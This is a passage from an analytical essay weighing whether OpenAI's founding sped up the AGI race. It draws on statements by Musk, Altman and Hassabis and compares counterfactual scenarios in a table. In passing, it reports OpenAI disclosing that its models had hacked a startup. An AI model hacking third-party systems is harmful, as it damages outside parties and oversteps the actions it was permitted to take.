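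These percentages are invented, but they show how much the result depends on treating the companies as independent. Their managers read the same papers and hired from the same universities, and few researchers outside OpenAI believed in its approach in early 2020. If all five companies shared one opinion, and so had a single 15% chance each year between them, it would take more than four years to reach 50%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Microsoft and Nvidia were already building larger models, which is evidence against a single shared opinion, though they did so partly in response to GPT-2. The record of simultaneous invention therefore makes a delay of one or two years more plausible than one of five, but a critic who argues for five has some evidence.

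### What the participants say now

Musk is the only founder who has said plainly that OpenAI's founding had the effect the critics describe. In an interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI", and that Anthropic had since split off from OpenAI and become the leader. He said these actions had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", and that "it just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI". He could be sad about that or "join the club", and he had joined. The transcript prints this passage under the interviewer's name, but the words can only be Musk's, and MyJoyOnline quotes the last part as his. According to MyJoyOnline, he gave the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked a startup, so he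 was not reacting to that news.

A founder's admission that his own project backfired deserves some weight, but Musk had several reasons to make it. He had lost his case against OpenAI two months earlier and, as The News International notes, intended to appeal. The admission also makes him a central figure in the history of AI. Most importantly, it gives him an excuse for his own company, xAI. In its article on the interview, The Economist wrote that his optimism about AI "conveniently serves his own interests". When he announced xAI in July 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) described him as joining the race after years of warning about it.

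Musk's two claims are also in tension. If founding OpenAI accelerated AI, then AI would have developed more slowly had he not done it. But if all roads lead to the same acceleration, the founding made no difference and he has nothing to regret. He may have meant that AI was going to speed up whatever he did, and that he added to it, which is reasonable but leaves open how much he added. He still wants competitors to restrain one another, though. He proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, inspect each other's new models for a week or two before release, so that they "keep each other honest". He had used nearly the same words about Google in 2018.

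Altman has commented on the question mainly through a joke at a critic's expense. On 3 February 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside polite discussion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might some day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. An article reposted in Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling, since Yudkowsky had said he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created.

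Whether or not Altman was trolling, his claim about DeepMind is broadly true. Hassabis met Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. If Yudkowsky's warnings helped start both laboratories, some of the blame for acceleration falls on people who were trying to prevent a disaster, and Altman had an obvious interest in spreading that blame. But Yudkowsky did not decide to start either laboratory, and he could hardly have foreseen that his readers would respond to his warnings by trying to build AGI. Altman and Musk chose to found OpenAI knowing that they were adding a competitor.

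Altman's remark also counts against the view that a race was bound to happen, because if one writer was critical to the decision to start OpenAI, the decision could easily have gone the other way. In private, Altman seems to have thought that OpenAI's choices affected how many competitors there would be. Willison quotes an email of 1 October 2022, released in Musk's lawsuit, in which Altman told the board that one of OpenAI's moves would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Within two months OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and money was pouring into its competitors.

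Hassabis has been the most consistent of the three. Five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In August 2025 he told the Guardian that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more things like AlphaFold. He had a grievance and ran a competitor when he said these things, so it suited him to say he had wanted to go slower. His complaint is also mainly about AI's release. He has described DeepMind as a 20-year project that began in 2010 and is on schedule, and in 2026 he still thought its broad course had gone "unbelievably well". If he is right, AGI is arriving roughly when he expected it to before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI's founding can't have sped it up very much. But a forecast from 2010 was too vague to measure this well, and he may have set aside some of those 20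 years for careful work at the end, time that competition has since taken away.

### What each side needs to be true

The table sets the alternatives side by side. The months and years are judgements based on the evidence about language models, not measurements.

| World without OpenAI | How much OpenAI sped things up | Who would control AGI | Evidence for | Evidence against | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
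| DeepMind leads alone and goes slowly | Several years, if it had paused near the end | One company, and largely one team inside it | Hassabis's plan; DeepMind's push for a safety board; LaMDA held back | Google refused DeepMind independence and an outside board; no pause in research | Critics |
| Google leads alone under commercial pressure | About a year for language models, more for public chatbots | One company and its main shareholders | BERT in search; DeepMind's rising costs; competition with Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft | Google protected its search business; its staff left to start companies | Defenders |
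| Another strong rival appears within a few years | Months to a year | Several companies, probably large ones | Bidding for Hinton's company and for DeepMind; Baidu's work on scaling; Chinese state plans | Few rivals cared about AGI before GPT-3 | Neither side, though both use it |

Critics can show that OpenAI sped up language models in any of these worlds. To show that it seriously reduced humanity's chances, they need the world with a careful DeepMind, because in the others somebody hurries anyway. That world requires DeepMind to keep a long lead, Google to let it use the lead for safety, and no comparable rival to appear in the meantime. If each of these had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 22%. Even at those odds, the loss could be serious. If a careful DeepMind would have cut the risk of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, a 22% chance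 of having one would have cut it by about two points on average, which is a great deal when the catastrophe is human extinction. But these odds don't support the stronger claim that OpenAI destroyed a safe path that already existed.

The case for founding OpenAI is strongest if Google would otherwise have pushed ahead alone for profit. In that case, OpenAI brought AGI about a year closer but broke up a monopoly. Defenders still have to believe that Google was fairly likely to misuse AGI and that OpenAI and its successors are less likely to.

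Defenders of OpenAI often claim that a race was inevitable, but this weakens their case as much as the critics'. Suppose that with no other possible rival, founding OpenAI would have lowered the risk of one company ruling the world by six percentage points and raised the risk of an accident by four. If there was a 75% chance that a similar rival would have appeared anyway, the founding lowered the first risk by only 1.5 points and raised the second by one. Both effects shrink by the same proportion. Anyone who says OpenAI can't be blamed for the race because it was coming anyway also has to give up the claim that OpenAI saved the world from a Google monopoly.

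Timing further weakens the founders' case. A competitor can speed up the race from the year it enters, but it is only needed as a counterweight once somebody is close to AGI. If another rival would have appeared in 2020 and caught up by 2025, OpenAI's earlier start gave little extra protection against a single owner, yet it had already made GPT-3 arrive sooner. Catching up that fast is possible, since Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI, founded in 2023, were both at or near the frontier within about three years. But they relied on methods that OpenAI had published and people whom OpenAI or DeepMind had trained. A newcomer facing a secretive Google in 2020 would have had a much harder time.

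The founders' best remaining argument is that OpenAI was a better rival than the one the world would otherwise have had. This was reasonable to believe in 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with a safety-minded staff and the likely alternatives were Facebook and Microsoft. It became harder to believe after OpenAI took Microsoft's money in 2019. The argument may still hold for Anthropic, which OpenAI's founders never planned and whose own founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in its leadership.
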